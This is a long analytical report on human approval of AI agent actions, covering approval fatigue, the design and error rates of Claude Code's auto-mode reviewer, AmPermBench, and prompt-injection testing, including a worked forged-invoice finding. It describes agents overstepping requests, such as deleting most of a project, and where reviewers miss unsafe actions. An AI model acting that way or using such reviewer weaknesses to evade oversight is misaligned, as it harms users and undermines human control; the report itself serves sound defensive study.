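Poor approval prompts can lead people to approve many unsafe requests even when they aren't fatigued. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made only 12 decisions each, yet those who saw the conventional prompt approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Approval prompts in commercial products typically show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), which gives people little information for judging a request.

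But better prompts take more effort to read. On a standard workload questionnaire, Hossain and colleagues' volunteers gave the conventional prompt an average score of 27.3 and the consequence ledger, the most effective screen, 43.0. A company that used the ledger for every action might worsen its employees' fatigue.

### Objections to the test

The true rate in ordinary work could be higher or lower than 13.6%. The testers worked in a temporary environment with nothing of their own to lose, so they had less reason to read a command than a developer who might delete a year of work. Their job was also to complete coding tasks, which may have encouraged them to keep clicking. But they knew they were taking part in an evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual, and the dangerous command was meant to be obvious.

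Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. It examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each session. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These users did have something to lose, but they had chosen their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so more false alarms about auto mode would lower its percentage without any reduction in harm.

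Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results to justify making it the default. The vendor recorded the decisions, which offers some protection against bias, but Anthropic chose the comparison. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't tell whether they resembled the ones the classifier's developers had prepared for. It also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the experiment, which matters because software that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

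In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. He also pointed out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, not of the experiment with testers.

Manual approval is a weak safeguard even if the exact figures are somewhat off. If people working on their own projects rejected four times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve nearly half. The comparison with auto mode is less certain because it depends on which commands Anthropic chose and how many harmless ones auto mode blocks.

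### A different experiment with a different result

Nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment independently. The closest comparison is Yan's study of people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task, such as buying travel insurance nobody had requested. The 34 people who had to approve or deny every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions, more than four times the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers.

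Yan's participants had an easier job in some ways, because they read plain-language descriptions instead of commands and answered only 18 requests. More than a third of those requests were overreach, so they had good reason to expect problems. But some of the overreach looked helpful, which made the job harder. For example, 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68% of the overreach.

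Another 44 people supervised the same day with a model that automatically allowed eight of the required actions and referred the other ten actions to them, including all seven cases of overreach. This group blocked 53.9% of the overreach, slightly less than the group that saw everything. It should have done better if the number of prompts had been the main problem. It also spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds compared with 8, without making better decisions. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, and the difference between the groups could be chance. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that fewer prompts will lead to better judgement.

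### Code reviewers over seven months

Both experiments were short. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed code written by agents for public software projects. It covered 11,429 reviews, and each person had reviewed at least ten changes proposed by agents.

Yu and colleagues compared the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews and found that the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. From the first tenth of reviewers' experience to the last, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. They think habituation best explains this combination, because a reviewer who had simply learned to trust the agents could approve more often while still inspecting the code closely.

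However, the number of comments is a poor measure of how carefully reviewers check code. Reviewers usually comment when they find something wrong, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments. The agents received updates during the study that may have improved their code, but Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly.

The typical change didn't get smaller, so size doesn't explain why approvals of agents' code rose. Reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything either, because approvals of code written by people in the same projects fell. These findings don't settle whether reviewers had become careless about agents' code or had correctly noticed that it was improving.

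The median time reviewers took to respond also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues suggest that agents' changes spent more time waiting in a queue. A slow approval therefore doesn't show that the reviewer checked the change carefully.

### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users are clicking reflexively, but careful users would also approve most requests if nearly all of them were safe.

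Suppose the company's clerks answer 10,000 requests to send an email and refuse 300 of them. Their approval rate is 97%, but it could arise in very different ways:

| | Dangerous requests | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Share of dangerous requests stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerks, few dangerous requests | 100 | 95 | 205 | 95% |
| Careless clerks, few dangerous requests | 100 | 14 | 286 | 14% |
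| Many dangerous requests | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 30% |

In general, let $d$ be the share of requests that are dangerous, $r$ the share of dangerous requests that people refuse, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that they refuse. Then:

$$\text{refusal rate} = d\,r + (1-d)\,f$$

The company wants to know $r$, but the approval rate gives it only the total. If 1% of requests were dangerous, clerks who refused only those would approve 99%, so a 97% rate could even mean that people were refusing too many requests.

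Anthropic's experiment is more informative than its approval rate because the experimenters knew which commands were dangerous. The clerks' employer could measure $r$ in a similar way by occasionally showing them fake requests to send the wrong attachment, with the email tool disconnected, and counting how many they refuse.

### Plans, allow-rules and bypassed prompts

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests for individual actions. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that people scrutinise plans more closely.

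That is probably true, since a plan describes the user's goal in terms the user can judge. But people can reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different approach. The 39% shows that users are willing to read a plan and disagree with it, but not that they would notice a dangerous step in the middle of one.

Many users have arranged to see fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without asking, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic says that 5% allow any shell command, while another 43% have broad rules such as `Bash(python:*)`. It considers such rules essentially equivalent to allowing everything. The Python rule covers only one program, but a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger.

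62% of users had at some point bypassed permission prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that bypasses prompts. The 25% is better evidence of regular practice, because the 62% includes people who did this once, perhaps in a disposable environment where nothing could go badly wrong.

The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that people still see, because someone who bypasses every prompt never approves or refuses one. It's also unclear from these figures why people turned the prompts off. Some were probably tired of them, others may have thought about the risk and accepted it, and others may have written a rule like `Bash(python:*)` without realising how much it allows.

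### The user's part in 290 file mishaps

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports that offer some evidence of what happens when people don't check an agent's actions. The reports cover February 2024 to March 2026 and include confirmed damage, demonstrated attacks and weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 by hand, had an agent label the whole set and then reviewed its labels.

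They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the reports, or 36%. In 80 of these, the user had chosen to approve actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't give the user enough information for a sensible decision. At least six reports fall into both groups, since the two counts add up to 111.

In most of the 105 reports, therefore, the user had turned the prompts off rather than clicked through a warning. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts per session and connect it to research on decision fatigue. That motive is plausible, but a report of a deleted folder often won't establish why the user changed a setting weeks earlier.

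Approval requests can be hard to understand even when the task is simple. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the approval request showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, edited it and searched for the result. It also included an option to stop asking about `sed -i`, the command that made the edit. A user who chose that option to get one word replaced could be allowing the agent to edit other files without asking.

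Interruptions can also lead people to turn off protections that work. Some coding agents run commands in a sandbox, which limits which files they can reach. When a legitimate command fails there, the agent asks to run it outside the sandbox, and repeated requests push users to disable the sandbox. A user of the coding tool Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

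These reports can't show how risky automatic approval is, because nobody counted the sessions in which it caused no trouble. They are also likely to miss cases of fatigue in which someone approved an action without reading a clear warning, because that person may be too embarrassed to report the result or may not remember seeing the warning.

### What practitioners say about their own attention

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. The answers overlap slightly because people do different things at different times.

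A third of respondents (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues suspect the real figure is higher because the answers were self-reported. The answers are also somewhat inconsistent. For example, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully.

The interviews describe several of the causes in the table above. One person who reads and approves each request called it exhausting, which is fatigue in the ordinary sense. Another worried about permissions at first but found that the requests were all similar and said, "So after that, I stopped caring", which sounds more like habituation. A third had three hours to deliver a piece of work and planned to read nothing and test the result at the end. A better-designed prompt would probably not have changed that choice, which was made under pressure.

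People still save some attention for requests that look serious. In the survey, 76.6% said they look more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it misses dangerous requests that look routine, such as a `cargo build` that runs a hidden script.

The respondents came through professional contacts and social media, so they may have stronger views about agents than most practitioners. Their answers can't establish how often people miss dangerous requests, but they do give a good reason not to treat a long run of approvals as evidence of a preference. Some software learns from a user's past decisions and stops asking about actions that the user usually allows. If the accounts assistant stopped asking after a clerk had approved 50 emails to the same supplier, it might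 be relying on approvals she gave without reading the emails.

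## Alternatives to approving each action

The company could keep its clerks reading the accounts assistant's requests by asking them less often, asking them something easier to judge, or leaving some decisions to software. The table compares eight ways of doing this.

| Alternative | How it works | Failure it addresses | Failure it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The agent works in an isolated area | Damage outside that area, whatever the cause | Wrong actions inside it, and anything that has to leave it |
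| Standing rule | Someone decides in advance to allow, ask about or forbid a kind of action | The same question many times over | Cases that the rule's author didn't foresee |
| Automated reviewer | A model allows or blocks each action | Attention that declines over a session | Misjudgements about what the user authorised |
| Approval of a plan | A person approves the steps before work starts | A misunderstood goal | A wrong value in an approved step |
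| Checkpoint | The agent stops partway for confirmation | An early error that spoils later work | Harm done before the checkpoint |
| Monitoring | A person watches and can interrupt | Visible trouble in slow work | Fast actions, and moments when nobody is looking |
| Undo period | Someone can cancel or reverse the action for a fixed time | A mistake that someone notices soon | A mistake nobody looks for, and leaked data |
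| Second approver | Another person also has to agree | One careless or dishonest approver, or a stolen login | A fact that neither person has |

### Sandboxes

A sandbox can limit which files a program may access and which network addresses it may contact. According to *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent write only to the folder where the user started it and its subfolders. Software enforces the limit, so nobody has to approve commands that stay within it. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure from Anthropic that sandboxing reduced Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

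A sandbox works equally well against attacks and honest mistakes, and it applies the same limits to the hundredth command as to the first. But useful work often requires access to things outside it. Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone must configure each new capability and any task that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation.

The accounts assistant could open suppliers' attachments in a sandbox with no credentials or network connection, where a malicious file could damage only a temporary copy. But payments have to reach the bank, and a sandbox that lets them out can't distinguish correct payments from wrong ones.

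### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented automated reviewer. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan unless someone has chosen otherwise. A project's own settings file can't switch off permission checks, and a session with that setting starts in manual mode. This is sensible because a stranger may have written the project.

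Anthropic's March 2026 article describes how the software handles each action:

1. When auto mode starts, it sets aside any allow-rule known to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as a rule that permits every Python command. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a code formatter, stay in force.
2. Tools on a fixed allow-list run at once. They can read and search files but can't change anything outside the agent's own notes and plans.
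3. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because people can inspect them later through version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file.
4. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a model that answers yes or no with a single token. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt. If it has no objection, the action runs.
5. If the filter objects, the model examines the same material again, this time reasoning in writing before it decides. This slower check can overrule the filter.
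6. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason and an instruction to find a safer way instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. If nobody is there to ask, the program stops.

The filter and the slower check receive only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead either check to a bad decision, for example through a claim that the user had implicitly approved something earlier. It also removes the results of tool calls, where most injected instructions would arrive. A separate detector scans those results and adds a warning if they look like an attack.

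Anthropic found that the reviewer was worse at catching overeager actions when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but then it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

Removing the tool results also prevents the reviewer from determining where a value came from. If a user never named a particular job, the reviewer can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. A similar reviewer for the accounts assistant would receive the clerk's request and a payment with an account number. It couldn't determine whether the number came from the approved records or a stranger's invoice, so the company would still need software that tracks the origin of data.

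The reviewer is instructed to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, a request to "clean up my branches" (separate lines of work on the same code) doesn't authorise deleting a batch of them. Anthropic has since blocked some actions outright in auto mode, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. To do these, a user must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

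### The error rates of March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The table shows how often it made the wrong decision with the fast filter alone and with the slower check added.

| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | With the slower check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
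| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The slower check makes the reviewer much less likely to stop harmless calls, but also somewhat less safe. Out of 10,000 harmless calls, the filter would stop 850, and the slower check would release all but 40 of those. It would also release about five of the 52 overeager actions that the filter had caught.

The 0.4% was measured on the work of one company's employees, who may use agents differently from other people. The 17% is less certain because it represents only about nine missed actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so actions that nobody noticed are missing. Anthropic used the same cases to tune the fast filter, which probably makes the result a little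 better than it would be on new cases.

When dangerous calls are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real catches. Suppose one call in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 10,000 calls, the reviewer would block about eight of the ten dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones, so about five out of six blocks would be mistaken. That is tolerable if the agent finds another way to do its work, but a person who had to examine every block would soon learn to expect false alarms.

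In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic says auto mode is a large improvement for people who would otherwise turn every check off, but arguably a step backwards for those who read every request carefully.

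In the later comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Serious harm, such as deleting rows from a live database, scored 7 or higher on Anthropic's ten-point scale. Auto mode also did better at every other level of severity tested. Besides the doubts about how users chose their mode and which sessions were flagged, some of the grades may be wrong. A model judged how explicitly the user had asked for each harmful action, which is the kind of judgement that auto mode's reviewer most often got wrong in March.

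Anthropic also hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to insert artificial attacks into recordings of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the code it was protecting, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo had already shown Anthropic some of those attacks, but the reviewer also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, it caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had caught before.

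### AmPermBench

Ji and colleagues independently tested auto mode with AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests that are easy to misinterpret. In one, a user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system running other jobs with similar names. The other requests involve deleting old branches or stored files and restarting faulty services. For each request, a fixed rule determines which items the agent may touch. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that would change something.

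| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| 160 that the reviewer checked | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| 93 file edits that it didn't check | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

The result in the last row follows from auto mode's design, which allows edits inside the project folder without review. Anthropic's reason is that people can inspect these edits through version control. That is a good reason for source code, but a weaker one for files that record the live state of a system, as the files in this test did. The reviewer also allowed most of the unsafe actions it did check.

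The 81% is consistent with Anthropic's 17% because Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden items side by side, while Anthropic collected mistakes from ordinary work. Ji and colleagues tested one model on simulated systems and ran each request once. Another model labelled which actions were safe, although a person who checked 50 of its labels agreed with 44. The results are for auto mode as of April 2026, before Anthropic gave the reviewer more information about the code.

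The test shows which cases are hard for this kind of reviewer. It allowed 94.4% of the unsafe actions when the user had named a single item, and 77.6% when the request could cover many. Differences between the tasks explain part of this gap, but Ji and colleagues suspect that the reviewer reacts more to the size of an operation than to whether the user is allowed to act on each item. A payment to the wrong one of two similarly named suppliers would be hard for such a reviewer to catch, because it looks like any other payment.

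The reviewer was stricter when requests concerned live systems, but not much more accurate. It allowed 74.7% of unsafe actions in those cases, compared with 88.1% on low-risk systems, and blocked 34.8% of safe actions, compared with 9.2%. Overall, the agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with no checks. A company whose requests are often this ambiguous would gain more from making them precise, for example by having clerks select a supplier from a list instead of typing a name.

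### Rules that users write themselves

Standing rules let people decide before the agent starts work, when they aren't in a hurry. Yan's study of a simulated day, with 113 participants, also tested whether this helps. Its hypotheses and analysis plan were registered before the main data collection. People who approved every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach, and those with an automated reviewer that referred doubtful actions to them blocked 53.9%.

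A third group of 35 people set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They blocked only 39.6% of the overreach. The table shows what happened to the seven unrequested actions in each person's day.

| Rule that applied | Blocked | Went ahead | Total |
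|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Ask | 66 | 133 | 199 |
| Never | 31 | 0 | 31 |
| **Total** | **97** | **148** | **245** |

The participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. It looks like a cautious compromise between "allow" and "never", but it only postpones the decision, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Every attempt to read private information that day was overreach, so a "never" rule would have stopped all of it without blocking anything useful. Ten people chose "never" for this category and 23 chose "ask". (They couldn't have known what the day would bring, and "never" rules in other categories did block 11 actions that the task required.)

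It isn't clear why this group approved so much. The people who were most wary of an action may have forbidden it in advance, so only the less wary were asked to approve it. That can't be the whole explanation, because when the automatic outcomes are included, 60% of the overreach went ahead in this group, compared with 40% in the group that was asked to approve each action.

Yan first assigned people to the three groups at random, but then recruited more people for the rules group alone because it was smaller than the others. Those late recruits may have differed from the rest, so Yan repeated the analysis on the first 100 submissions, which included only 16 usable participants in the rules group. These 16 blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach than the people who approved every action, compared with 20.1 points less in the full sample, so the late recruits didn't create the difference.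 The smaller gap between the rules group and the automated reviewer's group, 14.5 points, was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but they didn't reliably save time once the time spent writing them was counted. Participants felt about equally in control in all three groups, so a company can't judge whether a permission system works by how in control its employees feel.

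The study suggests that a standing rule helps only if it decides some actions in advance. It doesn't show that standing rules are a bad idea, because it used four broad categories and a day with no real consequences. Yan proposes narrower rules that people would find easier to commit to, such as allowing messages to one recipient while still asking about new ones. In a company, an administrator who knows the work can write such rules for everyone.

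### Predicting what a person would allow

Software could also learn the rules from people's earlier decisions. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people which personal data an assistant should share in various situations. They then built a system that predicts a person's answers from their earlier answers and those of similar people. Its predictions were right 85.1% of the time overall and 94.4% of the time when it was most confident, but using only the most confident predictions left many decisions unmade. For a person with no recorded decisions, its accuracy was 66.9%.

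Wu and colleagues studied access to data, not actions such as payments, and measured agreement with people's answers about imagined situations. People don't always act on such answers. In Yan's study, participants approved 24 of 56 requests to do things they had earlier said an assistant should never do. Software that learned from their answers would have refused all 56 requests, but it might have allowed many of them if it had learned from their later decisions instead.

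*Hedwig* (2026) describes a system that learns from users' approvals and adjusts how often a coding agent checks in with them. In one test, a user profile with a 95% approval rate led the system to check in less often and skip approval of low-risk plans, though it kept its checks on security-sensitive files. A user who approves without reading would therefore get even fewer chances to catch a mistake.

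### Plans and checkpoints

A person who approves a plan makes one decision instead of many, and that decision is about their own goal rather than a technical command. Reading the plan is also a good way to catch an agent's misunderstanding of the task. If a clerk asks the accounts assistant to "sort out" a disputed invoice and the plan begins with paying it, she can object before the assistant does anything.

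A plan usually describes steps without the details. "Pay the approved invoices" could be the right step even if an account number is wrong. The agent may also depart from the plan once it starts. Approving a plan is therefore safer when software holds the agent to the approved steps and separately checks the values in each tool call.

Checkpoints let people correct the work partway through. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first watched eight people use agents that asked for confirmation only at the end. Seven disliked this. When something went wrong, they tended to search the record from the beginning, find and correct the error, and have the agent redo everything after it.

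Each confirmation takes time, but so does redoing work. Suppose an agent makes a mistake at step 4 of a 30-step task. It has to redo 27 steps if the user checks only at the end, but only seven if the user checks after every ten steps. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checkpoints to minimise the total expected time. They tested it with 48 people, who each tried both the checkpoints and a single check at the end. The checkpoints reduced the time taken by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them.

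Zhou and colleagues were trying to save time, and the checkpoint that saves the most time may come too late to prevent harm. If the mistake at step 4 is a payment to the wrong supplier, a clerk who checks after step 10 can only discover that the money has gone. For the accounts assistant, the natural place for a checkpoint is after it has matched the invoices to the contracts and before it schedules any payments. The clerk could then look at the invoices that didn't match, the ones where her knowledge is useful.

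### Watching and interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions, according to Blockchain News. Interruptions rose from about 5% to 9% of turns. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a sign that users trust the agent more and have a better sense of when to step in.

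Other explanations are possible. Users who no longer get approval requests can't stop the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it instead. People who have used a product 750 times are also unlikely to be typical of those who start using it. Anthropic points out that the default settings at the time required manual approval, so part of the change may just be users adjusting the product to suit them. None of these figures measures whether the interruptions prevented any harm.

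Monitoring works best when the agent is slow enough for a person to follow and its mistakes are visible, but someone has to keep watching. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said that being able to take control at any time still left them unsure when to check, and anyone who looked away could easily miss an error. If a company relied on a clerk to watch the accounts assistant, she would no longer have to click to approve each action, but watching would still take up her time.

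The agent can do part of this work by stopping to ask when it is unsure. Digital Watch reports that on complex tasks, Claude Code pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. These questions can catch ambiguous requests, but they don't help when the agent is confidently wrong or has followed an attacker's instructions.

### Undo periods and second approvers

An undo period lets an action go ahead unless someone objects in time. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, or an option to undo the action afterwards. Users then don't have to approve every harmless action. But silence counts as permission, so an undo period protects the company only if someone checks during it and the company can bear the loss from any action that goes unchecked.

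A coding agent's commands can be reviewed after they run, because software can restore the files they changed. In the test system behind *Shall We Approve?* (2026), software rolls back any command that the automated reviewer blocks and gives the agent the reason. Rollback works for changes that stay inside the system. A company can hold an outgoing email on its own server for ten minutes so that it can still be cancelled, but nothing can undo the email once the recipient has read it.

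A second approver protects against one person's carelessness, dishonesty or stolen password. The benefit shrinks if both people look at the same screen and each assumes the other has checked it. Two checks can also miss the same cases, as the testers and auto mode often did in Anthropic's experiment. The company should therefore give each approver a different job. For example, a clerk could phone the supplier about a new account number while the finance manager compares the invoice with the contract.

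### A combination for the accounts assistant

The company should start with payments, since a wrong one could cost the most. The accounting system should enforce the standing rules already chosen for payments, which let the assistant pay approved accounts within the limits and forbid it to pay any other account. These rules don't depend on a model's judgement or a clerk's attention, so they block payment of the forged invoice even if the assistant has followed the instructions in it.

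Some wrong payments would satisfy every rule, such as one to a supplier whose name resembles the right one. The software should therefore schedule each payment a working day ahead and send a clerk a daily list with the unusual payments at the top. These include the first payment to a new supplier and any payment well above the supplier's average. If the clerk is away, the payments go ahead. This is acceptable because the limits cap the loss, and waiting for her would delay every supplier's money.

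Payments above the contract price can still go to the finance manager for approval, because there should be few of them. Adding a new payee account needs two people, because every later payment to that account relies on the decision. A clerk confirms the account by phone, and the finance manager then approves the record.

Emails need a different solution because nobody can recall them. Suppose 45 of the 60 weekly emails only give a payment date or ask for a missing invoice number. The assistant can send these as fixed sentences to addresses on file, without approval. That leaves 15 a week, or three a day, for a clerk to read. An automated reviewer should check those 15 first and block any that appear to contain another supplier's prices. It shouldn't be able to approve an email by itself, because AmPermBench suggests that such reviewers can be poor at judging exactly what a user has authorised.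 The approval screen shouldn't show a "checked" mark, because it might lead the clerk to read less carefully.

The other alternatives have smaller roles. The assistant opens attachments in a sandbox. It presents a plan only for unusual requests, because a clerk who approved the same weekly plan 50 times would stop reading it. Nobody has to watch the assistant work, but every clerk can use the stop button. The software doesn't learn permissions from past clicks, although it may suggest a narrower rule to the administrator.

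This leaves a clerk with three emails and one list a day, which she should be able to read properly. Occasional fake requests can test whether she does. If clerks approve most of the fakes even at this pace, the assistant should lose the ability to send free text. It could still draft emails for a clerk to send from her own mailbox.

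## How findings are tested, rated and published

The people who act on a finding usually weren't there for the test. A developer has to repair the weakness, and a manager has to accept whatever risk the repair leaves. The table shows a finding for the accounts assistant as it was before the company added any controls. The numbers are invented.

| Part | Finding 1: a stranger's invoice can choose the account that the assistant pays |
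|---|---|
| Boundary crossed | From the shared mailbox into the context, and from the context to the payment scheduler |
| Preconditions | The attacker knows the mailbox address and the name of a regular supplier. A clerk asks the assistant to process invoices. The attacker needs no login. |
| Evidence | On a copy of the system with a dummy bank, testers sent ten versions of a forged invoice and ran each ten times. The assistant scheduled a payment to the testers' account in 18 of the 100 runs. Four versions worked, in 8, 5, 4 and 1 of their ten runs. The testers kept the emails, the tool calls, the bank's log and the exact model version. |
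| Impact | A loss of up to the payment token's limit, which the company would rarely recover |
| Severity | High |
| Remedy | The accounting system refuses any account that is not in the approved records, and two people must agree to add one. |
| Retest | In the same 100 runs, the assistant requested the false payment 16 times, and the accounting system refused it every time. It also refused when testers used the token directly. |
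| Residual risk | The assistant could still pay the wrong approved supplier, within the limits. The finance director accepts this for six months. |

The repair worked because the accounting system refused the payment, but the model still treated the forged invoice as genuine about as often as before. A report needs to include both the payment outcomes and the model's behaviour to show that the repair worked and how much now depends on one check.

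When a fix is a rule in ordinary code, reading the rule is better evidence that it works than another hundred runs. But nobody can tell what a fix to a model or a filter will do by reading it. Repeating the original attacks may show only that the developers have blocked those particular attacks, so a retest should include new ones, as Apollo Research's retest of auto mode did.

### Stating a test when the result varies

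The same malicious email can fail on Monday and succeed on Tuesday, because a model's output can vary from run to run. "The attack worked" and "the assistant resisted the attack" are therefore both incomplete. A reader needs to know at least four things:

- **The attacker's knowledge.** Testers who can read the developer's instructions and see why each attempt failed will do better than a stranger sending email blind.
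- **The number of attempts.** This means both the number of different attacks and the number of times the testers ran each.
- **The version.** The model, the software around it, its settings and the developer's instructions can all change the result. A provider may also update a hosted model without the company changing anything.
- **The definition of success.** Testers might count a run when the model repeats the attacker's claim, when it writes the harmful tool call or when the money moves.

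A test should define a successful attack by the harm it causes rather than by one way of causing it. Otherwise, the test will miss leaks through other routes, such as a calendar invitation.

An average across attacks can also hide the most effective one. The forged invoices worked in 18% of runs overall, but the best version worked in 80%, and a criminal who had practised on a copy of the system would send that one. Reviewers should report the success rate for each attack as well as the average.

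A test with no successes still leaves some uncertainty. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. The approximate 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Ten failed attempts are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%. A hundred failed attempts lower that limit to 3%. A company would need about 3,000 failures in a row to rule out a rate above one in a thousand.

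### No success in 720 attempts

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode against prompt injection, and published the result in August 2026. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if, outside a test, it would have caused an irreversible action that could harm the user, such as leaking sensitive data, financial fraud or credential phishing. Anthropic didn't see the scenarios beforehand.

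| Model | Permission mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Anthropic's latest models | No permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Auto-review, in which a model reviews actions | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Full access | 19.03% |

The article is not entirely clear about whether the 720 attempts were for each model or for all three together. The percentages for GPT-5.6 Sol correspond to 42 and 137 successes out of 720, so each model probably had 720 attempts.

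None of the 720 attempts against each Claude model succeeded. The ten runs of each scenario are not independent evidence, because a model that detects a trick once will probably detect it again, so the last nine runs may add little to the first. The 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.4% if all 720 attempts were independent, and about 4% if each of the 72 scenarios counted only once.

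Statisticians describe the cases in between with a correlation $\rho$, which is 0 when the repeated runs are independent and 1 when they always agree. For ten runs of each scenario, the effective number of attempts is roughly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{720}{1 + 9\rho}$$

A correlation of 0.5 would make the test equivalent to about 131 independent attempts, with an upper limit of 2.3% on the success rate. The results can't be used to estimate the correlation because no attack succeeded. A careful report would give both 0.4% and 4% and state the assumption behind each.

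Both limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than the models in the table. Attackers who adapt have defeated many defences that did well against fixed sets of attacks. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that the security researcher Rehberger later attacked Opus 5 in auto mode. One method succeeded in three of five runs, and two versions of another succeeded in three of five and four of five. Five runs are far too few to estimate a success rate, as Rehberger acknowledged, but they are enough to show that the true rate for some attacks is well above 4%.

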